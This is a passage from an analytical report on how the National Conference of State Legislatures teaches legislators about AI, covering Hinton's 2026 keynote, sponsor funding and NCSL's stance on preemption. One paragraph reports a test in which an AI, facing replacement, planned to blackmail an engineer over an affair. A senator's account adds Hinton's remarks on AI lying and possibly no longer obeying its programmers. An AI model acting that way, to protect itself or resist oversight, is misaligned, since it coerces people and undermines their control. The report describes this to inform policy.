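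Clay (2026), a vice president of the consulting and lobbying firm Strategies 360, reports in *Bipartisanship in Action* that Hinton said states could lose tax revenue if AI replaces workers. Most states tax wages, so a company that replaces its employees with software could leave the state with less money just as more people need the state's help.

Hinton then disputed the industry's argument that regulation slows innovation. He compared innovation to a car's accelerator and regulation to its steering wheel, and said the purpose of rules is to make progress go "in the right direction." Hendrix heard some applause for this defense. The comparison is a good answer to people who oppose all rules, but it doesn't help a legislator choose between, say, a duty to test models and a duty to publish safety plans. In the published accounts of the talk, Hinton doesn't recommend any particular bill, although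 he had publicly supported SB 1047 in 2024.

Hinton also described a test in which an engineer was going to replace an AI, and the AI planned to blackmail the engineer by threatening to reveal an affair. Channel 8's *Geoffrey Hinton Warns* quotes him as saying that the AI "dreamed up" the plan by itself. The story matches experiments that the AI company Anthropic published in 2025. Anthropic's researchers invented a company and the affair, put both in emails that the model could read, and left it few other ways to avoid being replaced. The model came up with the threat without instructions, but legislators would need to know about the setup to judge how far the result applies to ordinary use.

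### What one senator took from Hinton's talk

Eric Buckson, a Republican state senator from Delaware, told Delaware Public Media that Hinton had shown examples of AI recognizing that a sentence was about itself and had talked about its capacity to lie or resist a request. According to Buckson, Hinton answered "Absolutely" to the question of whether AI might "no longer listen to the programmers." Buckson called this scary and said, "That's what we have to guard against."

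But Buckson didn't know how state lawmakers could do so. Delaware had just passed a bill on AI in medical settings, and Buckson thought such measures might be "low-hanging fruit" compared with the danger of relying on AI or of AI failing. He also worried that too much regulation could put the United States behind its competitors, which is close to the argument Hinton had tried to rebut. He looked to human oversight and to computer scientists and engineers to keep AI safe.

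So Buckson understood the danger but didn't mention any law that addresses it. California already required the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, which at least lets the public see part of what those engineers are doing. New York's RAISE Act was due to take effect in January 2027. A session on these laws right after the keynote would have given legislators like Buckson something to consider. He is only one listener, though, and a short news story may have left out much of what he said.

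### Jobs, children and adopting AI

The session "AI and the Future of Work" was so full that Clay couldn't get in. Maroney and Doug Fiefia, a Republican member of the Utah House, argued there that states can respond to job losses faster than the federal government, through education and retraining, according to Pluribus News' *Lawmakers tout states’ agility in responding to AI’s effects on labor market* (2026). Ed Osienski, a Delaware Democrat who chairs his state's House Labor Committee, sat on a panel about what state workforce boards should do, such as teaching workers new skills. States already know how to retrain workers, which may explain why the idea appeals to both parties, but retraining only works if there are jobs to retrain for, and Hinton was less sure that there would be.

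The panel on children was called "Who's Talking to Our Kids? Safety in the Age of AI." Alex Ambrose, a policy analyst at a Washington technology think tank, spoke about children's safety on chatbots, according to ITIF's *2026 National Conference of State Legislatures Legislative Summit* (2026). In what seems to be the same session, Austin Jenkins of Pluribus News questioned lawmakers from Oregon and Tennessee and an expert from the American Psychological Association. The earlier session on children in Boston was mostly about social media.

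At a session on federal technology trends, Maroney said Connecticut had amended its data privacy law nearly every year since passing it. Clay recommended the same approach for AI, so that lawmakers can fix gaps as the technology changes. This partly addresses the worry from 2023 that technical details go out of date, since a legislature willing to revisit the law can update a threshold.

Despite these sessions, Hendrix had the impression that the strongest interest was in adopting AI in government. Several sessions presented case studies and best practices, and Hinton's audience received stuffed toys of Nora, NCSL's chatbot dog, during the keynote. Clay, who attended the same Summit, wrote more about legislators' eagerness to make policy. Each account is one person's impression, and NCSL hasn't published attendance by session to check them against. The interest in adoption wasn't new. One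 of the two AI sessions in 2023 was a lesson in using a chatbot, and the opening speaker in 2024 urged states to use AI.

### From the Summit to the statehouse

Jacqui Irwin, a co-chair of NCSL's AI task force, said before the 2024 Summit that each legislator would be "better equipped to return to their state house" and deal with constituents' concerns about AI. No published survey or study appears to have tested this. NCSL's 2025 survey, in which 70% of legislators reported learning more about policy issues, covered the Summit as a whole. The Louisville poll measured opinion on election law, and nobody seems to have checked whether respondents later sponsored a bill.

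The best evidence of an effect is a group of legislators that Maroney led, separate from NCSL's task force. Its members announced it at the 2023 Summit and planned to write AI bills with common language. Besides Maroney, Axios named members from Colorado, California, Texas, Florida and Minnesota. When the group first met, on September 14, it had more than 60 legislators from nearly 30 states, according to Pluribus News' *AI spurs huddle of lawmakers from more than half of states* (2023). The Summit may have helped the group recruit, although Axios probably didn't list every state that already had a member.

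Rodriguez, who also belonged to the group, led Colorado's broad AI law through the legislature. The law passed in 2024 and followed the model of a bill by Maroney that failed in Connecticut. So two people who worked together at a Summit produced a law within a year. But the members had formed the group before announcing it and mostly met online, so they might have done the same without the Summit.

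Maroney planned to gather the group informally in Louisville, where three members told Pluribus News they hoped for similar bills in a dozen or more states in 2025. Katie Fry Hester, a Maryland Democrat, said success would mean California, Maryland, New York and Texas all passing laws with similar frameworks. A year later, only Texas among the four had enacted a broad AI law, and it was much narrower than Colorado's. Jenkins had expected lawmakers to coordinate more than they had on privacy, but he told Clark that California might still take a different approach.

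The group focused on transparency and discrimination. In 2023 Rodriguez told Axios that AI without limits might evolve into something like the Terminator, but the Colorado law deals with unfair decisions in areas such as jobs and loans. No similar account links SB 53 or the RAISE Act to a meeting at the Summit.

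## How neutral is NCSL's teaching on AI?

NCSL balances the two parties fairly well in its AI teaching. Its independence from corporate sponsors is harder to judge, and NCSL openly takes a side on the power of states to regulate AI. It promises legislatures "objective, nonpartisan, fact-based assistance," but a panel with one Republican and one Democrat can still favor the company that paid for it or assume that states should regulate AI.

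### Republicans and Democrats

NCSL balances its leadership by party, and both its technology committee and its AI task force have a co-chair from each party. The technology committee's co-chairs, Cindy Ryu, a Washington Democrat, and Paul Cutler, a Utah Republican, introduced its 2026 draft directive on AI. The 1,599 legislators who registered for the 2025 Summit were also split almost evenly between the parties.

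Conservatives have nevertheless complained for decades that NCSL leans left. The American Spectator's *Among the Tax-and-Spenders*, an account of an annual meeting in San Francisco, says NCSL has "historically advocated primarily liberal ideas." The writer, who attended on a scholarship from Americans for Tax Reform, thought this was probably because most state legislators were Democrats when NCSL began in 1975.

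The worst dispute came in 2009, when a majority of delegates at NCSL's annual meeting endorsed the Affordable Care Act while Congress was still debating it. The vote threatened to drive out Republicans, who already thought Democrats dominated the organization, according to Governing's *After More Than 30 Years, the Leader of State Legislatures to Step Down*. In NBC Miami's *Partisan Fracas at Lawmakers Summit*, a participant named Neufeld hoped the damage would not be permanent and urged legislators not to confuse NCSL with ideological groups such as the liberal Progressive States Network or the free-market American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC).

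A similar complaint came up in Wyoming in 2025. Bo Biteman, the Republican president of the state Senate, said a meeting of one national group had "kind of a liberal bent," but didn't say whether the group was NCSL or the western branch of the Council of State Governments. Wyoming's legislative leaders then asked both groups to justify their dues. Barry Usher, a Montana Republican who was NCSL's president-elect, told the leaders that one of his goals was "to change the perception that NCSL is a liberal organization." The director of Wyoming's legislative staff called the dues "an absolute bargain," and the leaders voted unanimously to keep paying, WyoFile reported.

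None of these critics mentioned AI. Party balance may also be easier to keep on AI than on health care, because Republicans and Democrats have both written state AI laws and the Senate rejected the federal moratorium on such laws almost unanimously. President Trump's later executive order against state AI laws makes that balance harder to keep, because NCSL opposes preemption and now disagrees with a Republican president.

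### What sponsors pay and what they get

The NCSL Foundation, created in 1982, raises money from companies, unions and nonprofits and gives most of it to NCSL. The Foundation had 307 sponsors in 2025, in four price tiers. The table below combines NCSL's count of sponsors with the Foundation's 2025 calendar of restricted meetings. The company names, except Credo AI, come from Whitney Curry Wimbish's May 2026 investigation in The American Prospect. Credo AI was a sponsor in January 2025.

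| Tier | Minimum per year | Sponsors | Examples from the AI industry | Restricted meetings open to the tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capitol Circle | $50,000 | 43 | Google, Amazon | Legislative leaders' symposiums; Emerging Leaders |
| Platinum | $30,000 | 68 | Meta, Apple | Legislative leaders' symposiums; Emerging Leaders |
| Gold | $15,000 | 109 | OpenAI, Anthropic | Emerging Leaders |
| Silver | $10,000 | 87 | Credo AI | Neither |

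The higher tiers mainly buy time with powerful legislators. The September 2025 symposium in Iceland, which was open to Google and Meta but not to OpenAI, drew more than 75 legislative leaders. Sponsors also get a lot of contact with legislators at ordinary meetings. About 950 sponsor representatives registered for the 2025 Summit, roughly three for every five legislators.

Some of the benefits directly concern what legislators learn. In a 2022 flyer, NCSL offered Capitol Circle sponsors the chance to suggest topics to the officers of its standing committees and to provide position papers for its website. The officers are free to ignore the suggestions. Sponsors could also direct $20,000 of their payment to particular programs, including a task force. For $5,000 of that, they could give a 30-minute presentation in the Summit's exhibit hall, which NCSL (2023) described as a way to "educate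 attendees on policy priorities." On its page for prospective sponsors, NCSL says they can "promote your positions."

Sponsors also help run the Foundation. The bylaws, included in its *Board of Directors Winter Meeting* (2025), reserve 28 of the board's 57 seats for employees of organizations that contribute. NCSL's officers, other legislators and legislative staff hold the remaining 29. In January 2025 the members included Ron Barnes, Google's head of state legislative affairs; Fred Zeytoonjian, a government affairs lawyer at Apple; and Michelle Peacock, who leads public policy at Waymo, the driverless car company owned by Google's parent. The Service Employees International Union and the Pew Charitable Trusts also had seats.

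Sponsors' employees can be one seat short of a majority on the board and still have a majority at a meeting if other members are absent. At the board's August 2024 meeting, just before the current bylaws took effect, 16 of the 29 members present worked for sponsors. But NCSL's Executive Committee elects the directors, can remove them, and controls the bylaws. The board's main power is over grants, and nothing in the bylaws lets it edit a policy brief or choose a speaker.

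Those grants do pay for much of the machinery behind NCSL's teaching. In fiscal 2025 the Foundation gave NCSL $3.4 million in 22 grants. The largest, $775,000, went to training for legislators and staff. Others included:

- $210,000 for the research tools behind NCSL's bill databases and its answers to legislators' questions
- $50,000 to help administer task forces and standing committees
- $45,000 for Base Camp
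- $27,500 for committee testimony, other technical help and legislators' visits to Congress
- $25,000 for the podcast

AI companies provide a small part of this money. At the minimum rates, Google and Amazon pay $50,000 each, Meta $30,000, and OpenAI and Anthropic $15,000 each. Together that is $160,000 a year, or 4.7% of the $3.4 million. It is about 2.4% of what sponsors pay in, since 307 sponsors at the minimum rates would contribute about $6.7 million. Wyoming, the least populous state, pays NCSL dues of about $293,500 every two years, or almost $147,000 a year, nearly as much as the five companies combined.

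So NCSL could afford to lose these companies' money. But the figures are minimums and leave out separate payments such as Amazon's sponsorship of an AI panel in 2023. A company could also influence a single session without supplying much of NCSL's budget.

### The American Prospect investigation

Former attendees told Wimbish that sponsors get more than NCSL advertises. They said executives who donate can set conference agendas and put their preferred speakers on panels. "Corporations pay to help create the agendas," one said. Two of the three critics spoke anonymously. The third, Joe Bolkcom, a Democrat who served 24 years in the Iowa Senate, said companies invest in NCSL when they have "hot issues" before the states.

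The most specific accusation concerns NCSL's task force on taxes. One of the anonymous attendees said its meetings were open to anyone until about ten years ago, with a nominal fee for people who weren't sponsors. NCSL then began charging at least $5,000 a year, and later $15,000. The fee bought a private dinner and a place on a call about the topics and speakers for future meetings. If that is accurate, paying participants had a say in the program before legislators saw it, and groups that couldn't pay did not.

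Wimbish also obtained 12 years of NCSL agendas. They list officials of the Council on State Taxation, which lobbies on taxes for large companies, on numerous panels, sometimes two on the same panel. The council is a Silver sponsor, the cheapest tier. The agendas are the strongest evidence in the investigation, but they don't show who invited the speakers. NCSL may have invited tax lobbyists because they know the subject, but that wouldn't explain why, according to one attendee, there were few speakers from the other side.

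The other main example is kratom, a plant that sellers promote for pain relief and for quitting opioids. The American Kratom Association, a Capitol Circle sponsor, had a platform to itself at a 2025 conference. Its lobbyist, Mac Haddow, called for what he considered commonsense kratom laws. Brian Patrick Kennedy, a Rhode Island legislator and then the Foundation's president, introduced Haddow as a "good friend." Haddow was also on the Foundation's board that January. Rhode Island's ban on kratom ended in April 2026, but Wimbish doesn't show that the speech had anything to do with it.

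NCSL didn't respond to Wimbish's questions about the criticism and declined to share the agenda for the Chicago Summit. A spokesperson said only that NCSL's money comes mainly from member dues and the Foundation. The dues are a safeguard because every state paid them in 2024, and legislatures that dislike the program can threaten to stop paying, as Wyoming's did.

Unions and nonprofits, including the AFL-CIO, AARP and the Environmental Defense Fund, also sponsor the Foundation. They make the sponsor list less one-sided on wages or pollution, but they add little balance on frontier models because the January 2025 list has no nonprofit devoted to AI safety.

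Critics of corporate influence have judged NCSL more kindly when comparing it with ALEC. *A Comparison of ALEC and NCSL*, by Page, Fischer and Bottari, says that corporate members of ALEC vote on model bills behind closed doors, while companies and lobbyists can't join NCSL's committees. A sponsor that suggests a speaker has much less power than one that votes on the text of a bill.

### Do sponsors shape the AI sessions?

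None of Wimbish's examples concerns AI. Eleven companies and business associations are known to have sent speakers to NCSL's AI sessions in 2023 and 2024. All but one, the Cantellus Group, are on the NCSL Foundation's sponsor list for January 2025: Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Oracle, Intuit, IBM, Deloitte, Credo AI, the software association BSA and the American Bankers Association.

This could be because paying helps a company get onto a panel, or because large companies with lobbyists in many states tend both to sponsor NCSL and to have experts it wants to hear from. Some companies may also have become sponsors after they spoke.

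Sponsors of the AI task force may join calls to plan its program, as sponsors of the tax task force reportedly do, but whether they do isn't public. NCSL has sold task force sponsorships, and private-sector sponsors attend the AI group's meetings. In January 2025, an employee funded by a Foundation grant was working to improve communication with task force sponsors. NCSL could clear up much of this by publishing who proposed and paid for each AI session.

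Sponsors don't control everything. Hinton defended regulation in the 2026 keynote, and the Consumer Federation of America, which wasn't on the sponsor list, shared a panel with the bankers in 2024. Academics and think tank researchers have also spoken.

Sponsors are more likely to influence what NCSL's sessions emphasize than to censor them. Google taught legislators to use its own chatbot, and IBM and Deloitte, which both sell services to governments, discussed how governments should adopt AI. Such sessions can be accurate and useful, but if companies supply many of the speakers, legislators will tend to hear more about using AI than about the duties a state might impose on its developers. The Credo AI speaker's incomplete summary of SB 1047 shows the risk of relying on a sponsor to explain a bill, even when there's no sign that the sponsor meant to mislead anyone.

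Neither Wimbish nor the conservative critics of NCSL systematically reviewed its AI materials. Such a review would compare sponsored sessions with unsponsored ones and check whether NCSL's accounts of bills include the main arguments of both supporters and opponents. A list of speakers can't show whether the teaching is neutral, since a professor may agree with a company and a company's employee may give a fair account of a law the company opposes.

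### Can NCSL be neutral about the power of states?

NCSL lobbies against federal preemption and does not claim to be neutral on it. At the 2025 Summit, NCSL turned an earlier resolution on AI into a policy directive. In the text it put to members, NCSL "strongly opposes" preemption of state AI laws and asks Congress for a baseline that states can exceed. The text appeared on NCSL's *Consent Calendar* (2025), a list of measures to be approved as a group, which suggests that it caused little controversy.

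The committee considered narrower proposals that summer, too. Members adopted one on AI in financial services, which warned of bias, cyberattacks and markets that depend too heavily on a single model. Another, by Rhode Island senator Victoria Gu, got as far as NCSL's policy book even though it would have cost AI companies money. It asked Congress to work with state regulators on liability insurance for advanced AI systems. Gu argued that such systems could cause more harm than their developers could pay for, and that insurance priced by risk would give companies a reason to be careful. Her proposal wasn't on the consent calendar, so members either considered it separately or dropped it.

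The 2026 draft goes further on frontier models. Besides testing before release, NCSL's committee wanted reporting duties for models that pose significant risks to national security or public safety, and a voluntary database of AI incidents. But the committee also favored a "use-specific approach" and wanted the reporting rules to "minimize compliance burdens." The use-specific approach is in tension with testing before release, which examines what a model can do regardless of its eventual use.

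NCSL addresses all these requests to the federal government. It says in its 2025 policy on the internet that it "rarely advocates for the consideration of legislation in state legislatures," but it allows exceptions in a crisis or when there is a serious threat of preemption.

The staff's May 2025 testimony in Vermont followed this rule and did not recommend any bill, even though NCSL was then fighting the moratorium in Congress. This approach is neutral on which law to pass but less neutral on whether to pass one, because maps of states that have acted can make inaction look like falling behind. A fuller briefing would also cover what the laws cost, whether they have worked, and what happened in states that relied on existing law, though little such evidence existed for most AI laws in 2025.

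The campaign against the moratorium is also some evidence against the charge that sponsors run NCSL. Major technology companies supported the moratorium, although Anthropic opposed it. NCSL still wrote to Congress against it and brought legislators to Washington to discuss it. Angelo Puppolo, the Massachusetts representative who introduced the 2025 directive, was on the Foundation's board with employees of Google and Apple in January 2025.

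The evidence is limited because state authority is NCSL's reason for existing and the last thing it would give up for a sponsor. A company could fail to change NCSL's position on state authority and still influence what legislators hear about a particular bill.

On preemption, NCSL's interest as an organization is a bigger problem than its sponsors. Supporters of a single federal law argue that companies shouldn't have to follow fifty sets of rules, especially for a frontier model that is the same product in every state. NCSL accepts versions of this argument on other issues. Its 2025 internet policy says that, because data crosses state lines, "there may be a need for uniformity in the regulatory environment." In its banking policy, NCSL acknowledges the benefits of a uniform national system for credit reporting and doesn't oppose preemption there "in limited areas." Its AI directives contain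 no similar concession. The closest is the 2026 draft, which would have federal law include transition periods and clauses preserving state laws while the states and Congress work toward "shared national goals."

NCSL can therefore be a reliable source on what a preemption bill would do to state laws, since its staff follow the subject closely, but it's a weaker source on whether the bill is a good idea. The January 2026 webinar on President Trump's executive order had this weakness. The speakers may well have explained the order accurately, and one of the two state senators among them was a Republican, but nobody on the panel came from the administration or from a company that wanted a national standard. One such speaker would have let legislators hear the case for preemption from someone who believes it.
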